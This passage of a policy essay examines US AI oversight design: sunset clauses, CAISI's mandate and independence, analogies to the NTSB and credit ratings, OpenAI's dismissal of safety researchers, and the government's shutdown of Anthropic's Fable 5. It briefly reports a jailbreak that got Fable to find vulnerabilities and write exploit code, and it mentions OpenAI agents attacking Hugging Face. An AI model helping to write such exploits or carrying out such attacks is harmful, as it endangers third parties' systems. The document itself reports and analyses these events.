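The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 put a three-year limit on both its main duties and its override of state laws. A company that disliked the federal audits might still lobby to renew them, because their expiry would also let states set their own rules. The limit could make both sides renegotiate this bargain periodically, but letting the provisions expire would not necessarily leave developers unregulated. The later FRONTIER Act has no such limit on its main duties.

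Three years is also very short for an institution that has to hire testers, write rules and approve auditors before it can do much. After six years, the chemical security programme was still years behind with its reviews. Congress might have to judge an AI agency that had barely started work. A longer period would give legislators better evidence but would also let a harmful or outdated rule last longer.

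How much a sunset reduces the added escalation risk depends on how often Congress renews the programme. Suppose that each year a reporting programme exists adds 0.3% (another invented figure) to the chance of a later unjustified restriction. Over 20 years, that comes to about 5.8%. If the programme needs renewal every five years and Congress grants it 80% of the time, the risk falls only to about 4.3%. At a renewal rate of 50%, it is about 2.8%. All three are well above the 1% at which the measure in the earlier example stopped being no-regret. A sunset on the restriction itself would instead limit how long the damage lasted if the restriction proved unjustified.

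The calculation leaves out the possibility that legislators will expand the programme at renewal. They have to reopen the law anyway, so an expansion needs no separate bill. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 extended it to more companies, and the Congressional Research Service lists compulsory sharing among the changes Congress could consider when it renews the cyber law. A sunset could therefore make a stricter law more likely in the year of the vote, even though it shortens the programme's expected life.

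Renewals also attract lobbying. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations signed a letter asking Congress to extend the cyber law to 2035. They wanted predictable legal protection, which is not a sinister aim. But frontier developers can afford to lobby at every renewal, and each vote gives them another chance to adjust a threshold or the definition of an approved test.

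An expiry date may also make it even harder to hire AI testers, since a government job that might disappear in three years is less attractive than a permanent one. It is unclear how many applicants this would deter, because CAISI already has an insecure budget and no statute establishing it, so its staff have never had much job security.

Congress could reduce the hiring problem by making the testing centre permanent and applying the sunset clause only to powers to compel developers. Staff would keep their jobs, and supporters would have to win a new vote to keep the compulsory powers. Critics who mainly fear restrictions might accept this, but it would not satisfy those who expect a permanent agency to spend the years before that vote arguing for more power.

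## Whether narrow mandates hold

Unlike a sunset clause, which limits how long a power lasts, a narrow mandate limits what a body may do for as long as it exists. How secure that limit is depends on whether an agency, the president or only the legislature can remove it.

### Four kinds of limit

Drafters who want to keep a testing or reporting body's mandate narrow have four main options. They can list the body's permitted tasks, expressly ban it from licensing, leave enforcement to a different body, or restrict how governments may use the information it collects.

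| Limit | Example | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| List of tasks | CAISI's present duties | The Commerce Secretary |
| Ban on licensing | The disclaimer in the June 2026 order | The president |
| Testing separate from enforcement | Accident investigators who cannot regulate airlines | Congress |
| Limits on use, set by regulation | Pilots' confidential safety reports | The aviation regulator, through a new regulation |
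| Limits on use, set by statute | The 2015 cyber information-sharing law | Congress, by repealing it or letting it expire |

CAISI's limits are weak at present. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the centre, so a secretary can also change its duties without asking Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill that would write the centre into law, uses three of the four tools. It lists the director's duties, such as arranging voluntary tests and supporting voluntary standards. It denies the director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". If a developer shares information with the centre, the bill forbids every level of government to use it to regulate the activity concerned.

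The list of duties is much looser than the ban. Its last item lets the director take any other action they consider necessary for the centre's purposes, which include measuring risks to economic security and keeping the United States ahead in AI. The director would also define which systems count as frontier systems. So the centre could take up new subjects without going back to Congress, but it could not order a developer to do anything. That should mostly reassure someone who fears licensing, but not someone who fears the agency will drift into new subjects.

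### Accident investigators who cannot regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the best evidence that a narrow mandate can last. Before 1967, the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator that Stigler criticised, also investigated airline accidents. Congress moved that work to the NTSB, which was at first part of the new Department of Transportation. The board became fully independent in 1975 because its investigators might have to blame the department's own regulators.

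The board can demand evidence, and it publishes what it thinks caused each accident. It sends recommendations to whoever could act on them, such as a regulator or a manufacturer, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. If the recipient is the Secretary of Transportation, the law requires a reply within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board then monitors each recommendation until it is closed, which usually takes several years. The board's only judicial function restrains regulators. It hears appeals against penalties that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) imposes, according to NTSB's *2024 Annual Report to Congress*.

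Most recipients do what the board asks. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* gives an older count of more than 12,100 recommendations since 1967, with a success rate of almost 82%. That is a high rate for a body that cannot compel anyone, although the board itself decides which responses count as acceptable. Some recipients act on far fewer recommendations. Trains' *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism centre's finding that the federal railway regulator had acted on five of 81.

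When recipients don't act on the board's recommendations, it campaigns for them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the board made 50 recommendations, including the permanent closure of the helicopter route past the airport. Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* reports that the Senate and the House passed different bills in response. In AVweb's *NTSB*, the board's head of aviation safety objects to efforts to "water-down" its recommendations. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) insisted that all 50 were necessary to prevent another such accident.

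So the board does press for stricter rules, as the foothold objection predicts, but it wants other agencies to make and enforce them. It has also tried to expand its own field. In 2021 it proposed regulations that asserted its authority to investigate commercial space accidents. Leaders of the House Science Committee objected that the law did not support this, and in 2022 the board and the FAA agreed on how to divide the investigations. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* includes commercial space among the fields it covers. But the board was seeking a right to investigate in that dispute, and it does not appear to have campaigned for the power to write transport rules.

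A critic can answer that Congress had little reason to give the NTSB regulatory power, because the FAA and other regulators already had it. The Toxics Release Inventory example has the same weakness, since the agency that ran it could already require permits. AI has no general regulator, so if a future Congress wanted one, an evaluation body would face less competition for the job than the NTSB did.

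### Reports that governments may not use for punishment

Aviation also has a long-running scheme that separates the collection of reports from enforcement. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

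The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 so that such warnings would reach more people. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA's staff remove identifying details before adding a report to the public database. The programme has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

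Two promises protect the person who reports. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. The FAA also has a policy of waiving the penalty when it learns of a violation from another source, if the pilot reported it within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and meets a few other conditions. The FAA could change the policy by itself, and in 1979 it made the waiver less generous. To change the regulation, it would normally have to publish a proposal and take comments, which gives pilots time to object. Neither change would need an act of Congress. The scheme has lasted for half a century mainly because the FAA would soon stop receiving reports if it broke these promises.

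The 2015 cyber information-sharing law contains a similar promise. Governments may not use the threat information a company shares under the law to regulate that company's lawful activities or to bring an enforcement action over them. But agencies that already have authority over cybersecurity may use the information to inform new regulations for information systems. A company is therefore safe from a penalty based on its own report, but the report may contribute to a rule that later binds its whole industry.

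The AI Security and Innovation Act has no such exception, so it is stricter than the cyber law here, but it is weaker on what happens after expiry. Information that companies share before the cyber law expires stays protected afterwards. The AI bill's section on the testing centre would end five years after enactment, and the June text has no clause to keep protecting information that developers have already handed over. In the fourth year, a developer might reasonably hesitate to give the centre its most sensitive test results.

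Even a strict limit on data leaves regulators free to learn from the centre's methods. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, calls the centre's evaluations essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators". A financial regulator, for example, could adopt a test the centre developed and use its own powers to make banks run it. People who want existing regulators to be competent will see that as the centre's purpose, while those who expect regulators to overreach will count it towards *e*, the added escalation risk.

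### The cybersecurity agency and election misinformation

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is the most disputed recent case of an American body that moved beyond its apparent purpose. Congress created it in 2018, within the Department of Homeland Security, to help protect government networks and critical infrastructure. The department's secretary had already added election systems to its list of critical infrastructure in January 2017.

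The agency's work on elections then grew in small steps, none of which Congress voted on individually. A task force began by countering foreign influence campaigns. During the 2020 election, staff forwarded complaints about false posts from state and local officials to social media companies, and the agency ran a website that corrected rumours about voting. In 2021 the agency turned the task force into a team whose wider remit included false information from domestic sources. That November its director, Jen Easterly, argued that the most critical infrastructure was "cognitive".

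Critics think the agency plainly exceeded its mandate. A 2023 report by the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee accused it of colluding with technology companies to censor Americans. On this view, Congress told the agency to protect voting machines and networks, and that mandate does not cover what citizens write about an election. Critics also doubt that complying with a request from a homeland security agency is ever truly voluntary.

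The agency's defenders reply that a false post about an election's date can disrupt the vote as surely as a hacked computer. They point out that election officials asked for the help, and that the agency told the companies in its messages that it neither had nor sought the power to remove posts. The department's inspector general did not treat the work as outside the agency's mandate either, and in 2022 he recommended a more unified strategy against disinformation.

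The courts did not rule on whether the agency's founding statute covered the work. A federal appeals court ruled in October 2023 that the agency had probably violated the First Amendment, but in June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs had not shown that they were entitled to sue.

The agency also retreated without action by Congress. It stopped forwarding complaints before the 2022 election. After President Trump returned to office in 2025, it put staff who had worked on misinformation on leave, suspended its other election work for a review, and stopped funding a centre through which election offices shared warnings about cyberattacks. These cuts therefore included work well inside the original mandate. The rest of the agency survived, and MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency in November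 2026, slightly more than the year before.

The defenders have a fair case that the first steps were within the mandate, because false instructions about how to vote affect the running of an election. Easterly's idea of cognitive infrastructure is much harder to defend, since it could cover almost any public argument. A ban on regulation would not have prevented any of this, because the cybersecurity agency gave no orders to social media companies. It took on new subjects under a broad word in its mandate, and the AI Security and Innovation Act's last duty would give the testing centre at least as much room to do the same.

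### What two Supreme Court decisions changed

Agencies that claim binding powers now face stricter courts. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a plan by the Environmental Protection Agency to set emission limits so low that electricity companies would have had to shift from coal to gas and renewable energy. The agency relied on a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that an agency claiming power over a question of such economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Lawyers call this the major questions doctrine.

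*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also applies to smaller questions. Since 1984, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a rule called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The case arose because the fisheries regulator had made herring boats pay up to about $710 a day for the observers who monitored them, although the statute did not expressly allow this for their fishery.

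An AI developer required to pay a private verifier would be in a position close to that of the herring boats in *Loper Bright*, which had to pay for onboard observers. After that decision, an agency could hardly impose such a duty by reading it into a law about voluntary standards. A testing centre that claimed the power to forbid releases would also face a challenge under the major questions doctrine. *Loper Bright* and that doctrine make it much less likely that an agency could turn itself into a licensing authority, and none of the historical cases of agency growth happened under both.

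The two decisions leave three gaps. First, courts review an agency's action only when somebody with a right to sue challenges it, and a developer that gives in to informal pressure may never go to court. Second, Congress can deliberately grant discretion. *Loper Bright* accepts that a statute may leave some matters to an agency, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate". The FRONTIER Act, the federal audit bill that the U.S. House of Representatives published in July, would let officials make any other rules "reasonably necessary" for overseeing verifiers, and judges would probably allow them some latitude there. Third, neither decision prevents Congress from granting a power in clear words.

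### A ready-made body for the next Congress

The foothold objection remains strongest at this last gap. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority that wanted licensing could repeal the ban in the AI Security and Innovation Act with the same kind of vote that passed it. The ban would still be useful, because Volokh's small steps depend on going unnoticed, and people would probably notice a vote to repeal a ban on regulation.

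The June 2026 draft of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) shows how convenient it is for a legislature to add a power to an existing body. The draft lists 27 duties for CAISI. Most are advisory, such as identifying the occupations in which people most need AI training, but the 24th is to license the independent verification organisations that would audit developers. CAISI would set their qualifications, receive their audits, refer violations to the attorney general, and revoke the licences of verifiers that broke the rules. It would also recommend new laws or regulations if the audits suggested a need for them.

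The draft kept the limit on regulatory use of information that a company shares with the centre, but it is unclear whether that limit would also cover an audit that a verifier submits about the company. The draft would also loosen Congress's control over the centre's money, because the centre could charge verifiers and large developers fees to recover its costs and spend those fees without a new appropriation.

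The sponsors presented licensed verifiers as an alternative to a federal regulator. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private organisations are "inherently more agile" than a regulator and can use the same technology as the laboratories. This is a reasonable argument for private verifiers, but the centre would still have gained the power to license them and a legal duty to tell Congress when stricter rules might be warranted.

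Seven weeks later the sponsors gave licensing to the FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary of Commerce instead. The separate AI Security and Innovation Act would keep the testing centre free of regulatory power. Committee boundaries may have influenced the change as much as principle did, but it restored the separation between testing and enforcement that has worked for the NTSB.

The separation would be weaker than the NTSB's, because both offices would be in the Commerce Department. Before issuing a final order to suspend a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to apply any relevant testing methods that the department had published. The testing centre would be the obvious office to write those methods, so it could follow its mandate fully and still supply part of the case for a suspension. Most people would want it to do that if a model were about to cause a catastrophe.

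From the start, outsiders wanted the government to have stronger powers. On the day the bill was introduced, Fathom (2026), which promotes licensed verification, asked Congress to give the government "a fuller range of tools" to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

A narrow mandate can also lead a determined legislature to use a different body. The American AI Security Act, the November bill for compulsory reviews, would assign the reviews to the National Security Agency, so limits on CAISI's powers would not affect them. This makes a narrow mandate a weaker safeguard, but it also weakens the foothold objection, because it suggests that Congress does not need a civilian testing centre to adopt something close to licensing.

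Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a testing centre adds two percentage points to the chance of an unjustified restriction. Officials who stretch its mandate account for 0.8 of a point, and later legislation that builds on the centre accounts for 1.2. If courts enforced the mandate perfectly, they would remove the risk from officials, but the remaining 1.2 points would still exceed the 1% at which the measure in the earlier example stopped being no-regret.

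## Whether independence guards against capture and expansion

A narrow mandate limits what a testing body may do, but someone can still influence its findings or stop it from publishing them. Supporters of capacity building therefore often want the body to be independent. Independence can mean freedom from the companies the body tests, from elected politicians, or from the body's own interest in growing, and a rule that secures one of these freedoms often weakens another.

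| Independence from | Common protection | What the protection can cost |
|---|---|---|
| The companies tested | Public funding; limits on hiring from those companies | Fewer testers who know how frontier models work |
| Elected politicians | Fixed terms; dismissal only for misconduct | Voters cannot easily rein in a body that expands |
| The body's own interest in growing | Yearly budgets; outside reviews | Politicians can punish unwelcome findings |

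Suppose the president can dismiss the head of an AI agency only for serious misconduct. The head can then publish an embarrassing report about a company the president favours. But the head can also spend years campaigning for wider powers, and voters who object can't stop this by electing a different president. If Congress controls the agency through its budget instead, it could use that control to limit the agency's growth, but also to block the report.

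### Political interference in CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post found that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, a company it was already quarrelling with over military use of its models. In the department's milder account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, officials picked Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding, and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

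One can reasonably argue that a recent Anthropic employee should not hold a job that involves testing Anthropic's models. But Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety that summer, so the administration does not seem to have applied a general rule against people from AI companies. Such a rule would guard against capture without singling out one employer, though it would exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

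In May the department deleted, without explanation, the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites the Wall Street Journal, which linked the pause to fears that advanced models could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Those fears are a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, or to delay a report until a company has fixed a weakness, but a much weaker reason to withhold every result.

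Members of both parties objected. In *CAISI Letter*, sent to the White House, Republican senator Budd (2026) supports the NSA's role in testing but asks the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to justify the leadership changes, the deleted agreements and the halt to reports.

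The halt was not total. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out in July, and NIST has since listed an item on another model, GLM-5.3, and guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. But both models are Chinese, so assessing them was unlikely to embarrass an American developer. Even the work on Chinese models seems to have narrowed. Khanna complains that CAISI stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in them, although the administration, in its own AI Action Plan, had told CAISI to study both.

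Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not by November, when the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from two unnamed former officials and the White House did not answer specific questions. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that a finding was altered, but if the centre doesn't publish its assessments, outsiders are unlikely to notice if one is.

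The foothold objection is usually that an agency will serve its own interests or those of the companies, which leaves out capture by politicians. In 2026, politicians weakened CAISI's leadership and restricted its publications, apparently without any company asking them to. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the Journal's report.

Political capture changes both sides of the no-regret test. It reduces *B*₀, the benefit if AI is harmless, because a report that nobody outside the government can read doesn't help customers, researchers or the press find ordinary failures. It could lower *e*, the added escalation risk, because a silenced agency would struggle to argue for licensing, or raise it, because an agency under political control could supply a technical excuse for restricting a company the president dislikes. There is no sign that CAISI did this when the administration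 withdrew Anthropic's models, although its staff appear to have tested one of them days earlier.

### Why Britain's institute still publishes

UK AISI has no more formal independence than CAISI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a minister. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as UK AISI's interim director. But it has kept publishing. In July 2026 it released results for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared them with its earlier tests, and announced that it would test Kimi K3 in the same way.

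The legal position of the two bodies cannot explain this difference. A more likely explanation is that British ministers have wanted the institute to publish, or at least have not minded. That could change with a new minister or a dispute with a developer. Moving the institute to arm's length from ministers, as Peter Kyle proposed in 2024, would give it a protection that it still lacks.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, has stronger protection. Under a 2011 law, the chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its leaders, and the office must publish at least two forecasts a year. It has no power over taxes or spending. In September 2022 the government bypassed it by announcing large tax cuts without a forecast, although the office had offered to prepare one. An AI institute with similar protection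 could publish its regular reports even if ministers disliked them, but ministers might still release a policy without asking for its advice.

### The limits of protection from dismissal

American law now makes it much harder to protect the head of a regulator from dismissal. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without good cause. Congress gave similar protection to dozens of other boards and commissions. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three.

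The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president, who can dismiss them at will. The court counted issuing binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in the government's name as executive power. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". The court did not decide what happens to "inferior officers", whom the head of a department appoints and supervises.

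*Slaughter* matters less for CAISI's director, who had no protection from removal to lose, than for proposals to create a separate AI regulator. If Congress set up a commission that could license models, the president could very probably dismiss its members for refusing to favour one company or punish another. A commission that only tested models and published the results might have a better claim to protection, since the court declined to define the outer limits of executive power. But the majority also wrote that if anything more was left of *Humphrey's*, it was overruled, so nobody drafting a bill could rely on that claim.

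The NTSB, whose mandate has stayed narrow, may be vulnerable too. It mostly investigates and recommends, but it also hears appeals against aviation penalties, and deciding cases is one of the functions the court called executive. Trump had already dismissed one of its members in 2025.

The ruling weakens one part of the foothold objection but strengthens another. An agency now has less room to expand against the president's wishes, because the president can replace its leaders. But Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a concurring opinion that a president would probably veto a bill that took powers away from an agency the president controls. Congress might therefore need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to undo a grant of power that it made by an ordinary vote. A legislator who supports an AI regulator because its commissioners will be independent could end up strengthening the White House.

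The Congressional Research Service lists some tools Congress still has: Senate confirmation for more officials, quorum requirements for commissions, and voting rules that require support from a member of the minority party. These would slow an expansion as well as a political vendetta, but they could also stop the agency from acting in an emergency. For a body that only tests models, a duty to publish might do more good than job security. If the law required CAISI to release a summary of each assessment within, say, 90 days, that duty would remain even if the director were dismissed. An administration could still classify too much, so the law would also need to limit what officials may withhold.

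### Private assessors and the lesson of credit ratings

Private verification would put testing beyond the direct control of politicians, but it could put companies in control instead. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

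Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s the largest agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. The agencies switched at different times, which allowed researchers to compare them. In "Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?", Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) looked at bonds that both Moody's and Standard & Poor's had rated. Moody's ratings were higher while it was the only one of the two charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds where Standard & Poor's had more to gain, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

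The consequences were much greater once the agencies rated complicated packages of mortgages and other debt. Griffin and Tang (2012), in "Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?", studied 916 such packages and found that a leading agency often gave its top rating to a larger share of the debt than its own model supported. The packages with the largest excess later suffered the worst downgrades. According to the official inquiry into the crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Fees do not explain all of this, because the models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake.

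Government rules made the problem worse by giving ratings a legal value. Banks and some investment funds needed highly rated securities to satisfy their regulators, so they had a reason to buy them even if they doubted the ratings. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy calls this a regulatory licence. An early version of California's SB 813 would have created one for AI. According to The Dispatch in 2025, a developer that met the standards of a licensed private organisation would have been protected from lawsuits over harm its models caused. Developers would have had good reason to look for the organisation with the easiest standards. The article also warned that governments might stop building their own expertise if they handed the work to private bodies, in which case private verification would undermine capacity building.

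The FRONTIER Act would only partly fix this problem. It would set a minimum standard by licensing verifiers, but a very large developer would still hire its own verifier. Because so few companies are that large, losing one client could hurt a verifier more than losing an ordinary issuer hurt Moody's.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the threat of losing a licence would need to be. Suppose a verifier has five clients, each paying $10 million a year, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing a client by 20 percentage points. The harsh report then costs the verifier an expected $2 million a year. A lenient report might lead to the loss of its licence, and so of all $50 million in annual fees. Leniency is more profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is at least 4%. If officials rarely recheck a verifier's work, the chance could easily be lower.

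Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests this can work. "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. The auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

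The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show what pooled payment would achieve alone. Checking a pollution reading is also easier than checking a judgement that an AI model is safe. If companies paid into a pool but still chose their assessors, the assessors would still have an incentive to please them. Getting such a scheme adopted may be harder than designing it. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64–35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law replaced the requirement with a study, and regulators never set up the board.

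Someone would also have to run an assignment scheme for AI. If a government office chose the assessors or could withdraw their licences, politicians could pressure assessors through it, and after *Slaughter* its head probably could not resist the president for long. Assigning licensed assessors by a fixed lottery, and letting them appeal to a court before losing a licence, would leave less room for favouritism by companies or officials.

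### The OpenAI dismissals

Assessors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had allowed to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

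The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account, which appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI was looking for the source of a news story about the design of its model Astra. Its security staff asked to examine the researchers' personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on METR's investigation. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to the news site.

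The three researchers say that OpenAI's reasons were a pretext. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told Balesni that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies having shared the company's intellectual property. It objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, but he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that "talking to METR was my job." It told Wang that she had opened an executive's email. She says that she opened it by mistake, reported it at once, and had asked the company long before to remove her access. All three had been pressing OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning visible to human monitors, and Korbak believes he lost his job because of this.

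OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to a statement in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), an internal investigation also found a serious breach of trust that the researchers' public letter did not cover. The company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it agrees with the letter's recommendations, including bringing in outside assessors.

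Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have legal reasons not to publish its evidence against a former employee. But a company that had retaliated would also have good reason not to admit it, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out. The effect on assessors may be similar either way. Employees now know that contact with an evaluator can be used as part of a case for firing them, and Korbak says that former colleagues are afraid to talk to outsiders. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

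On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Some of the terms protect their independence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and that Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Other terms leave OpenAI with a good deal of control. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, less than METR had proposed. Zvi also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

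In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", though not access to the designs of its models. The dismissed researchers think OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Nobody forced either company to admit assessors, so both could set the terms. A law could instead give assessors a right to question staff, and could protect the employees who answer. SB 53 already protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but its protection does not cover an ordinary conversation with a private evaluator.

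## Whether restrictions come anyway when capacity is missing

Sunset clauses, narrow mandates and independence are meant to stop a new body from leading to unjustified restrictions. Supporters of capacity building also reply more directly that governments restrict technology after a shock whether or not they have a specialist body. This extends IFP's worry that unprepared governments choose crude measures. Bullock suggests that if fast progress makes the public demand regulation, AI companies might prefer a government that can respond in a competent, targeted way.

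If this is right, the added escalation risk, *e*, could be negative, because testers might talk officials out of a restriction. Capacity could also reduce the harm a restriction does, even if it makes one more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an unjustified restriction without a testing centre, and that restriction would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 10. With a centre, the chance rises to 12%, but the restriction is narrower and does only 70 units of harm. The expected harm falls to 8.4, even though *e* is two percentage points. The centre would make things worse only if the narrower restriction did more than about 83 units of harm.

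### How the government took Fable offline

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for cyberdefence. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that the government had not objected (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

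Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that other companies' models worried him too.

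On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, then gave it 90 minutes. Late that afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

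The two sides disagree about whether this was necessary. A senior White House official, quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company later tried Amazon's technique on other models. By its account, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

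The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to get access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

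### The legal basis for the order

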